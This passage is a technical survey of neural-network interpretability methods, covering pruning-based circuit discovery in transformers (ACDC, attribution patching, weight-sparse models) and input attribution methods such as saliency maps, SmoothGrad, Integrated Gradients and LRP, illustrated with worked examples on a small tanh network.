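Replacing outputs with cluster averages also loses information. In the example network, y = tanh(2a + b) − tanh(2a − b), each hidden unit's outputs over the nine points form three clusters, with averages of −0.87, 0 and 0.87. The extracted rule is that y = 1.74b if a is 0, and y = 0 otherwise. The rule accounts for 94% of the output's variance and is much easier to understand than the formula. But it implies that b has no effect when a is 1, whereas the network's output rises from −0.23 to 0.23 as b goes from −1 to 1.

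### Spare parts and retrained parts

A network may still work without a part because another part does the same job. Suppose an output unit computes tanh(3h₁ + 3h₂), and both hidden units give 1. The output is 1.000. Removing one hidden unit lowers it only to 0.995, but removing both lowers it to 0. Testing the deletion of one unit at a time would therefore make both look useless. Retesting after each deletion would keep one of them, but the choice would be arbitrary, and a diagram of the pruned network would not show the other.

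Segee and Carter, in *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*, tested in 1991 whether larger networks have such reserves. They trained networks with one input to compute its sine, and trained identical copies with skeletonization, removing the least relevant unit after every 500 passes through the data. Then they set each weight to zero in turn. In a typical pair, the unpruned network had 180 weights and the pruned one 62, yet the unpruned one tolerated the loss of a weight no better. Deleting any one of several weights raised its typical error by at least 0.707, about as much as the sine itself typically differs from zero. (The paper's conclusion calls such networks "inherently fault tolerant", but the results and the next sentence make clear that a "not" is missing.)

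This supports using pruning to explain how a network does its task, because the 118 extra weights evidently weren't backups for the important ones. The large weights of the two networks also matched almost one to one, so pruning mainly removed small weights and kept the same solution. But both networks started from the same initial weights, and a function of one input allows fewer alternative solutions than the train problem.

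Retraining also makes a pruned network harder to interpret, because it can give the remaining parts functions they didn't have before. Optimal Brain Surgeon's corrections have the same effect without retraining. In the three-weight example of the previous section, deleting weight 1 raised weight 2 from 0.8 to 1.25, so input 2 partly compensated for the loss of input 1. Using the new weight to describe the old network would overstate how much that network relied on input 2. Mozer and Smolensky noticed that removing a hidden unit often left performance above their training criterion even without retraining, and in such cases the remaining parts at least do what they did before.

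### Cutting connections while one behaviour survives

Researchers who study language models have largely stopped retraining. Instead, they look for the parts of a fixed model that produce one particular behaviour, and call these parts a circuit. A circuit is faithful if it produces the behaviour in the same way as the full model.

The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each list separately. Heads and MLPs add their results to the lists, so each can pass information directly to any later head or MLP.

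Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for circuits. One of their tests used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers, and prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". The model tends to continue with a number above 17. For comparison, the test also needs corrupted prompts, in which the starting year gives no reason to prefer one ending over another. The procedure, ACDC, works backwards from the output:

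1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store what every connection carries.
2. Run it on the normal prompts, but let one connection carry its stored value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the predictions have moved from those of the full model, using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.
4. If this divergence has risen by less than a fixed threshold, leave the connection corrupted for good. Otherwise restore it.
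5. Go on to the next connection, and continue until none remain untested.

ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these connections covered all five types of component in the circuit they had described.

Whether a unit seems important depends on the value that replaces its output. At (0.5, 1) in the example network, hidden unit 1 gives 0.964 and hidden unit 2 gives 0. Setting unit 2 to zero therefore leaves y unchanged, and the unit seems irrelevant. If the replacement values instead come from the corrupted input (0.5, −1), where unit 1 gives 0 and unit 2 gives 0.964, replacing either unit's output alone lowers y from 0.964 to 0, so both units matter equally. Using corrupted values identifies the units that distinguish the two inputs, including those that zero ablation misses because they are inactive at the original input.

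Conmy and colleagues preferred corrupted values because zeros can put a model in a state that no real text produces. But on two tiny transformers built to run known programs, ACDC did badly with corrupted values and recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. The results also depended on the performance measure and, in one case, on the order in which ACDC tested the connections.

Another test used a circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand in 2022. Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to", the circuit predicts "Mary". Some of its 26 attention heads, the name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. Negative name movers lower the score for "Mary", and backup name movers take over when the name movers fail. ACDC found the negative heads only with very low thresholds, and not at all when it was set to preserve the score for the right name.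 Deleting a negative head raises this score, which looks like an improvement even though the head is part of how the model works. The backup heads resemble the spare units in the tanh example, since deleting them alone may have little effect.

Conmy and colleagues point out that people who find a circuit by hand may miss connections or include unnecessary ones. Even a perfect match with a circuit found by hand would therefore not prove that the circuit is right. Conmy and colleagues also noted that the early hope that pruning would make networks interpretable had led to limited progress.

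### Attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all replacements at once from a gradient. If h is a unit's value on the normal prompt, h′ its value on the corrupted prompt and M the chosen measure of performance, the estimated effect of the replacement is

(h′ − h) × ∂M/∂h.

Attribution patching takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass. With h′ = 0, its estimate becomes −h ∂M/∂h, which is skeletonization's estimate of relevance with M as the error. It has the same weakness at a minimum. The KL divergence between the full model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero and every connection would seem irrelevant. The method therefore needs another measure, such as the difference between the scores for "Mary" and "John".

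The estimate can also fail because the replacement changes the value by a large amount. In the example network at (0.5, 1), the sensitivity of y to a is −1.86. If the corrupted input has a = −0.5, the estimated change in y is −1 × −1.86 = 1.86, but the actual change is 0 because y is 0.964 at both points.

A 2023 paper by Syed, Rager and Conmy on attribution patching, a gradient-based method, is titled *Attribution patching outperforms automated circuit discovery*. A gradient-based ranking can beat one based on actual deletions if single deletions reveal too little. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) compared the two approaches on features, which are units of a second network trained to imitate a language model's MLPs. Most features had no effect when deleted one at a time. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect. The deletion method had to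 rank the rest at random, so its circuits stopped improving beyond that number of features, and gradient-based methods did better.

Gradients do not always reveal the importance of hidden units that can substitute for each other. In the example with tanh(3h₁ + 3h₂), the output is so saturated that its derivative with respect to either hidden unit is below 0.0001.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced attribution graphs in 2025. They use features of the same kind instead of MLP units, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. For one prompt, the method replaces the MLPs with the network that imitates them, holds the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt, and adds correction terms for the imitation's errors. Each feature's direct effect on another is then a simple product, which becomes a link in the graph. The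 drawing omits features and links with little influence on the output, but the calculation still includes them, so they need no substitute values. To test faithfulness, researchers suppress or amplify a feature in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that this method has produced circuits for many behaviours of commercial models. But they object that it doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, and that links become noisy unless the graph covers only a single prompt. They also warn that circuits made of learned features may partly reflect the chosen features rather than the model's own mechanism.

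Work from 2026 addresses both the noise and the dependence on features. Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, describes "interference weights", connections between features that are irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behaviour. They arise because many features share a limited number of channels, so two features that never interact on real text can still appear strongly connected. If researchers could reliably identify these weights, removing them could leave the circuits that the model uses. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that learned features may be unnecessary. They report that ordinary MLP units describe a model's computation about as sparsely as learned features do, and they trace circuits directly through these units.

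### Fewer weights without a simpler computation

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested whether pruning a whole model first makes its circuits smaller, using vision transformers, which classify images. After pruning had removed 70% or 90% of the weights, the circuits for individual image classes contained about a third or a ninth as many weights, respectively. That is roughly the reduction expected if pruning thinned every part of the model equally, and the circuits' share of the remaining weights did not shrink.

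The circuits of four pruned models, measured in units instead of weights, were slightly larger than those of the original at the same fidelity, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points of all units. Part of this difference may come from the test, because pruned models tolerate having random units replaced by their averages less well and so may need larger circuits to pass. When units were instead replaced with activity from other images, one pruned model still had larger circuits, while another showed no clear difference. Neither version of the test supports the idea that fewer weights mean a simpler computation.

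Pruning can also change what a circuit does while leaving all its parts in place. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed 30% of GPT-2's MLP units without retraining. All 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit remained, but the share of sentences in which the model preferred the right name fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, well below chance. The name movers still copied names, but they now attended mostly to "John". One of them gave 60% of its attention to the wrong name and 12% to the right one.

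Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute this to the loss of the largest MLP units, although they describe removing the smallest in their method. They also used a single random seed. Perplexity rose from 11.5 to 74.6 and accuracy on the task itself collapsed, but a drawing of the remaining parts would have suggested that the circuit was intact, because it only shows which heads survived.

### Transformers trained with mostly zero weights

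Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead made the model sparse during training. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A unit with so few connections can hardly take part in many unrelated computations.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. To find a task's circuit, they put a gate on every unit and channel, as in skeletonization, but trained the gates instead of leaving them at 1. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the gates to favour correct answers with few gates open. A closed gate replaced a unit's activity with its average over the training text. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds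 to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The parts outside a circuit were unnecessary for its task, and replacing only the parts inside it severely damaged performance. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections. One MLP unit detected an opening quotation mark, and another registered its type. An attention head then copied the type to the end of the text.

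The circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. The average shrinks as text is added, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long enough list would make the model close too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This result is better evidence than accuracy after ablation, because such lists were not used to find the circuit.

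The results come from small models and simple tasks. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each, including removing unnecessary nodes by hand. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so the researchers don't expect them to match the most capable models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models.

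### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks, but only some sparse models did on the third. The circuits also looked easy to interpret, but Drori found several failures when checking whether they matched what the unpruned models did.

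One check ran the gate search on a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Since the search can assemble a circuit for a behaviour the model never learned, it may also assemble a new mechanism for a behaviour the model did learn.

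Pruning also changed the roles of individual nodes. In one pruned model, a node was active for questions and helped choose between a question mark and a full stop. In the original model, the same node's activity at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question. Another circuit had lost the attention pattern that the original model used to find a name. Its head attended equally to every word, which worked only because the remaining nodes responded only to names.

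The clearest evidence came from prompts with two people, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. The prompts used in the search always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite pronoun to the second person's. This trick fails when both people have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in such cases, so it wasn't relying on the trick. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when both people had the same gender. As in the train problem, circuits with equally good scores solved the task in different ways, but here some of them demonstrably didn't use the model's method.

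Drori replaced closed nodes with zeros because this gave smaller circuits than average values did, but later suspected that averages might have been more faithful. Normalisation, which rescales a transformer's activity to a standard size, also helped the small circuits by amplifying the weaker activity left after most nodes were closed. Fixing the scale at its original values made the circuits much larger. It also made them generalise more like the original model in a larger model, but less so in a smaller one.

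These results are evidence against the search procedure, but not necessarily against sparse training. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, because their pruning doesn't directly optimise performance on the task, but notes that someone still needs to check this. A commenter on the post suggested that a search can choose deletions whose harmful effects cancel out. The proposed remedy is to delete random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and to accept a circuit only if it keeps working whichever ones are deleted.

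## From input sensitivities to saliency maps

Circuits describe what happens inside a network, while saliency maps return to its inputs. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of a picture by their influence on the score an image classifier gives to one class, such as "dog". Their procedure was:

1. Run the network on the picture I₀ and choose a class c, for instance the one with the highest score S_c.
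2. Run back-propagation from S_c down to the pixels, which gives w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.
3. Take the absolute value of every derivative. A colour picture has three values per pixel, so keep the largest of the three.
4. Arrange the results in the shape of the picture.

Step 2 computes input sensitivities. The vector w is the row of the Jacobian for class c at one data point. Simonyan and colleagues justified this step with a first-order Taylor expansion. Near I₀, the score is approximately wᵀI plus a constant, so w can be read like the weights of a linear model. They used the raw score instead of the class probability, because a probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall.

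### One picture instead of a dataset

The formula was familiar, but the inputs differed greatly from those of the ecologists' networks. The classifier in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) takes 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Unlike a patient's age, which means the same thing in every case, a given pixel may show a dog's ear in one picture and sky in the next. Averaging its slope over a dataset would therefore reveal little, so each picture has to be analysed separately. A ranked list of 150,528 numbers would also be unreadable, but people can read a heat map at a glance.

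Drawing a saliency map requires choices that a table of slopes does not. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that a few pixels have such large gradients that the rest of the map can look almost black, so they capped the values at the 99th percentile. They also found absolute values clearer for photographs. A ball gives negative slopes if it is darker than its background and positive slopes if it is brighter, although both are evidence for "ball". The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in their data.

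Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects. They sampled the object's colours from the pixels with the highest 5% of values and the background's colours from those with the lowest 30%, and a segmentation program used these samples to outline the object. In a competition that allowed five guesses per picture, the method had an error of 46.4%. The winning entry had an error of 29.9%, but Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network without information about where the objects were. Large slopes evidently tend to lie on or near the object.

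*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) had already defined the explanation of a single decision as the gradient of the class probability at that data point. One of its examples is the iris data, where Pizarroso and colleagues drew a wrong conclusion about *versicolor* from a mean slope. Gradients for single flowers avoid this mistake because they show that the effect of petal size has opposite signs for *setosa* and *virginica*.

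The gradient is zero at data points where the class probability is at its maximum. Baehrens and colleagues suggested using the Hessian there, as Optimal Brain Damage does at a minimum of the error. The direction of greatest curvature shows which inputs matter, but not whether to raise or lower them. Like the gradient, the Hessian fails if the probability is flat in a whole region.

### Covering parts of the picture

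Zeiler and Fergus changed the input by a finite amount instead. They moved a grey square across the picture, ran the network at every position and recorded the probability of the correct class. They called this a sensitivity analysis. It applies the older procedure of changing one input and rerunning the network to a patch of neighbouring pixels.

In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face greatly lowered the probability of "Pomeranian" and changed the network's prediction to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active feature map in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside the network is therefore poor evidence that a feature matters to the output.

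The result depends on the size of the square. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) compared several sizes, and only the larger squares produced maps that focused on the main subject. This is probably because neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so covering a few of them removes little of it, as with correlated inputs. A grey square also creates a picture unlike any in the training data. The method is also slow, and Bau estimates that it takes hundreds of runs for one picture.

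Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covered random combinations of regions:

1. Draw a coarse grid of zeros and ones, in which each cell is 1 with probability p.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the picture, and crop it at a random position. This gives a mask M with values from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the picture by the mask, run the network and record the class probability f(I ⊙ M), where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel.
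4. Repeat with N masks, and score each pixel λ by

S(λ) = (1 / (E[M] N)) Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) Mᵢ(λ).

A pixel's score estimates the network's average output over the masks that leave that pixel visible. A first-order Sobol index also starts from an average output with one input fixed and the others varying. Building the masks from a coarse grid keeps the number of possible masks manageable and avoids scattered single-pixel changes, which can drastically alter a classifier's answer. The method needs no access to the network's weights or gradients. In one photograph of sheep, it showed that a classifier's answer "cow" came from the only black sheep.

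A RISE score has no natural zero. Suppose each input of the example network, y = tanh(2a + b) − tanh(2a − b), is kept or set to 0 with equal probability at (0.5, 1). The output is 0.96 if both inputs stay, 1.52 if only b stays, and 0 otherwise. Input a scores (0.96 + 0)/2 = 0.48 and b scores (0.96 + 1.52)/2 = 1.24. The score for a is positive even though keeping a lowers the output on average. Subtracting the overall average of 0.62 makes it negative.

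### Averaging the gradient under noise

Gradient maps of photographs look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. They changed a picture so slightly that nobody could see the difference, and the derivatives for one pixel changed considerably along the way. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the picture n times and averages the gradients:

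SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇S_c(x + noiseₖ), with the noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends noise with a standard deviation σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little improvement beyond 50 samples. The method extends the older practice of averaging derivatives over a dataset, but uses noisy copies of one picture in place of the dataset. It also resembles adding noise to an input and measuring the error, except that it averages derivatives instead of errors.

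SmoothGrad largely removes the effect of the term 0.01 tanh(200a), which raised the example network's slope at a = 0 by 2 in an earlier section. With σ = 0.2 (10% of the range from −1 to 1), the term adds only 0.04 to the slope. SmoothGrad changes the sensitivities less where there is no such artefact. At (0.5, 1) in the original example network, they change from −1.86 and 1.07 to −1.51 and 0.95.

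The noise can push inputs outside their valid range. At (0.5, 1), b is at its upper limit, so half the noisy values of b are higher than any in the data. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that such samples add noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, and estimates the proportion of this noise at up to 12.6%.

Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye, because nobody knows what the correct map of a photograph would look like. They acknowledged that the speckles might accurately describe what the network does, in which case smoothing removes information that someone studying the network would want.

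### How would the output change, and what produced it?

A gradient measures how the output would change if an input changed. An attribution divides the output itself among the inputs. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments that grow to a total of

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂.

The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into the second investment. But suppose someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The first then contributed $105,000 to the total and the second only $10,000 (the article misprints this as $1,000). Both rankings are correct, since one measures the effect of an extra dollar and the other measures how much each investment contributed. Ancona and colleagues call these local and global attribution, where "global" means relative to a baseline, not averaged over a dataset.

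In this linear case, the attribution is each input times its slope. Applied to a network, the same calculation is called gradient × input:

Rᵢ = xᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ.

Multiplying the derivative by the input gives a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the input were set to zero. Skeletonization uses the same estimate for network units, and SNIP uses it for connections. The product doesn't depend on the input's unit of measurement, because changing that unit scales the derivative and the input by reciprocal factors. But it does depend on where the scale places zero, so a temperature gets a different score in degrees Celsius than in kelvins.

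Multiplying the gradient by the input makes saliency maps for images look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of this sharpness may come from the image itself. An edge in the image can appear in the map even if the gradient has none. If black is stored as 0, a black ball on a white background can never be highlighted.

At (0.5, 1) in the example network, gradient × input gives 0.5 × −1.86 = −0.93 for a and 1 × 1.07 = 1.07 for b. These add up to 0.14, although the output is 0.96. The shortfall comes from hidden unit 1, which receives 2 and is nearly saturated. Its slope there is 0.071, and multiplying that slope by the full input gives only 2 × 0.071 = 0.14, while the unit outputs 0.96. Hidden unit 2 receives 0, and its two contributions, −1 through a and 1 through b, cancel.

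Surveys sometimes blur the distinction between sensitivity and attribution. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2022) says that Simonyan and colleagues multiplied each derivative by its input, but the maps in their paper show only the absolute values of the derivatives.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the effect of saturation with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input gives x no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Their solution is to average the gradient over the whole way from a baseline x′ to the input x:

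IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In practice one computes it as follows:

1. Choose a baseline that represents the absence of information, such as a black picture.
2. Divide the straight line from the baseline to the input into m equal steps, and compute the gradient at the end of each step.
3. Average the gradients, and multiply each input's average by its distance from the baseline.
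4. Check that the scores add up to the output at x minus the output at x′. If they don't, use more steps.

The sum in step 4 is exact when the integral is computed exactly, a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because integrating the slope along a path gives the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the exact value, but a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

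For the example network, take the baseline (0, 0), where the output is 0. On the way to (0.5, 1), hidden unit 1's weighted sum rises steadily from 0 to 2, so its average slope is tanh(2)/2 = 0.482. Hidden unit 2 receives 0 all the way, because 2a and b stay equal, so its slope is always 1. The scores are

- a: 0.5 × (2 × 0.482 − 2 × 1) = −0.52
- b: 1 × (0.482 + 1) = 1.48

which add up to 0.96, the output. Using 20 steps instead of the exact integral gives a sum of 0.917, which is 4.8% too low, and 100 steps reduce the shortfall to 1%.

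The only change from the gradient × input calculation is the slope of hidden unit 1, which goes from 0.071 to 0.482, but the ranking of the inputs is also different. At this point, a matters more by sensitivity (−1.86 against 1.07), while b matters more by attribution. A small change in a would have the larger effect, but b is the main reason the output is 0.96 instead of 0. The score for b exceeds the output because the score for a is negative.

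Completeness helps find faults because it makes scores comparable as shares of a total. In a network that predicted whether molecules are active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores despite having different neighbours. They traced this to an error in the architecture, which did not properly combine information about atoms and their bonds. In a network that classified questions, the scores showed that the network had learned to associate the name "Charles" with yes-or-no questions.

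### The baseline is part of the question

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a network output close to zero. A black image usually meets both conditions, but so does an image of random noise, and the two can give different maps.

In the example network the output is 0 whenever b is 0, so many baselines meet the first condition. They give these scores for the same input, (0.5, 1):

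| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −0.52 | 1.48 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| (−0.5, 1) | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

The score for a can be negative, zero or positive depending on the baseline, and none of these is wrong. With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores account for the difference between the output of 0.96 and the output when both inputs are zero. With (1, 0), the score for a includes the effect of lowering a from 1 to 0.5, which raised the output. In the last row, the output is the same at the baseline as at the input, so there is no difference to explain. For a medical network, a healthy patient would often be a more sensible baseline than a patient whose measurements are all zero.

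The scores depend on the path as well as its starting point. From (0, 0), changing a first and then b gives a score of 0 for a and 0.96 for b. Changing b first gives −0.56 for a and 1.52 for b. All these paths satisfy completeness. Shapley values average the scores over every order of changing the inputs one at a time, which here gives −0.28 for a and 1.24 for b.

Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the simplest path and treats interchangeable inputs equally. They also cited a theorem from economics as proof that path methods are the only ones to satisfy a certain set of axioms. Others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, according to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), who prove four replacements with different axioms in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

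Axioms can narrow the choice of method only for people who accept them. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, the smaller input, while Shapley values assign half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two is somewhat subjective.

### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides the output one layer at a time. Ancona and colleagues describe it in this way:

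1. Give the chosen output unit a relevance equal to its output.
2. Divide each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its weighted sum. Unit i's share of unit j's relevance is wⱼᵢhᵢ divided by that sum.
3. Add up the shares that each unit receives, and continue down to the inputs.

Relevance in LRP differs from relevance in skeletonization. The older method most similar to LRP is Garson's algorithm, but LRP multiplies each weight by the activity passing through it and keeps the sign. Its scores therefore describe a single input example, and contributions from opposing paths can cancel.

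The division in step 2 causes trouble when a weighted sum is close to zero, so the usual version adds a small number ε to the absolute value of the denominator. The example network has this problem at (0.5, 1). Hidden unit 1 splits its relevance of 0.964 equally between a and b, because each contributes 1 to its sum of 2. Hidden unit 2 has a relevance of 0 and a sum of 0, to which a contributes 1 and b contributes −1. With ε in the denominator, it passes on nothing, so both inputs score 0.48.

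But if b is 0.999 instead of 1, and ε is much smaller than 0.001, the second unit passes about −1 to a and 1 to b. The scores are −0.52 and 1.48, as with Integrated Gradients. Changing b by 0.001 moves the score for a from 0.48 to −0.52 but hardly changes the output.

### When the methods agree

Ancona and colleagues proved that the ε form of LRP is gradient × input, except that the backward pass replaces each unit's slope f′(z) with f(z)/z, the unit's output divided by its weighted sum. For tanh and ReLU, this ratio is the average slope between 0 and z. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity at a baseline, uses the average slope between the unit's weighted sum at the baseline and z.

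Every attribution in this group is therefore a distance from a baseline times some kind of slope. The table compares them at (0.5, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), treating LRP as the limit for values of b close to 1:

| Method | Slope used | Score for a | Score for b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | At the input itself | −0.93 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | Average while only that input changes | −0.56 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
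| Integrated Gradients | Average while all inputs change together | −0.52 | 1.48 | 0.96 |
| DeepLIFT and LRP | Average within each unit | −0.52 | 1.48 | 0.96 |

The last two rows agree because the network has a single hidden layer and a linear output. As the inputs move along the straight line, each hidden unit's sum changes at a constant rate, so averaging along the line and averaging within each unit give the same result. This no longer holds with more layers, because the average of a product of slopes generally differs from the product of their averages. Ancona and colleagues still found DeepLIFT a good and faster approximation to Integrated Gradients on several tasks, but it failed on networks that multiply activities together, such as those with gates.

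Other equivalences depend on the activation function:

- If every unit is a ReLU, LRP is identical to gradient × input, because f(z)/z and f′(z) are both 1 for positive z and both 0 for negative z.
- If the units have no biases and f(0) = 0, LRP is identical to DeepLIFT with a baseline of zero.
- If f(0) is not 0, as with the logistic curve, LRP can break down. At z = 0.01 the ratio f(z)/z is about 50, although the logistic curve's slope never exceeds 0.25.
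- If the network is linear, all the methods in the table agree.

Methods that average within each unit can also give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). At (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same scores in the first network, but 2 and −1 in the second. Whether LRP also fails here, as Sundararajan and colleagues say it does, depends on how it treats biases. The version that Ancona and colleagues analyse gives 3 and −1 for both networks, because it equals gradient × input when all units are ReLUs.

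One score per input cannot describe the effect of removing every possible combination of inputs unless the network behaves linearly. In the example, setting a to 0 changes the output by 0.56 in one direction, and setting b to 0 changes it by 0.96 in the other. Scores that match these two effects add up to 0.40, but setting both inputs to 0 removes 0.96 from the output.

Ancona and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with occlusion of single pixels on a picture of a handwritten zero. Only Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty centre. When they removed pixels in order of score, occlusion's choices had the larger effect at first, but Integrated Gradients' choices did after about 20 removals. A single pixel in the centre hardly matters, but the whole empty area does. Occlusion is better for finding a few important inputs, and Integrated Gradients is better for finding inputs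 that act together.

### What the later authors took from the earlier ones

Judging by the citations, researchers seem to have mostly rediscovered the older methods. Simonyan and colleagues list 13 works, none on the sensitivity analysis of the 1990s, though they mention that Baehrens and colleagues used a similar technique. Zeiler and Fergus use the term "sensitivity analysis" but cite none of the earlier work on it. They cite a 1989 paper by Le Cun, Denker and others on reading zip codes, but not Optimal Brain Damage, which Le Cun and Denker wrote at about the same time.

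Baehrens and colleagues provide the closest link between input sensitivities and saliency maps. They knew of input pruning but dismissed it because it took "solely an ensemble view", ranking inputs for a whole dataset. This fairly describes most of that work, although it averaged derivatives computed for single cases. Baehrens and colleagues also discuss a 2002 method by Féraud and Clérot that varies one input of a multilayer perceptron while holding the others fixed, much as Lek's profiles do. By their own account, Lemaire and Féraud had applied a similar approach to single cases in 2007.

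SmoothGrad repeats an idea from a paper it cites. Baehrens and colleagues had proposed averaging the gradients in a window around a data point to reduce the influence of outliers in the training data. Smilkov and colleagues cited them for the gradient map but not for the averaging. They believed that nobody had directly addressed sharp fluctuations as a cause of noisy maps.

Integrated Gradients has a different origin. Sundararajan and colleagues trace it to a 1974 method by Aumann and Shapley for sharing a project's cost among its participants. They cite a 2016 paper for the problem of saturation, although Mozer and Smolensky had warned about it in the 1980s.

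Researchers may have known of a method they did not cite. The gradient is also easy to reinvent from back-propagation, and Bau suggests that the plain gradient map may be too simple to credit to anyone. The newer work added completeness, explicit baselines and proofs of when two methods agree, which have no clear counterpart in the older papers.

### Words instead of pixels

In a language model, the methods above score every number in a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the input. Adding these scores gives one score per token. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that translated English into German, and the network's output of "morgen" was attributed mostly to "morning". Their baseline set the embeddings to zero. This doesn't correspond to any real text, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.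 Bau points to Inseq, a software library that applies saliency methods to language models.

Researchers also apply gradients to units inside language models. The survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) mentions work that used gradients to guide a search for where a model stores particular facts. The survey cautions that gradient-based explanations are only as good as the linear approximation behind them.

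Attribution patching has the same form as gradient × input, with a corrupted prompt as the baseline and the sign reversed. In the previous section, it wrongly predicted a large change in the example network's output when a went from 0.5 to −0.5. Averaging the gradient between the two values, as Integrated Gradients does, correctly predicts no change.

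## Testing whether importance scores are right

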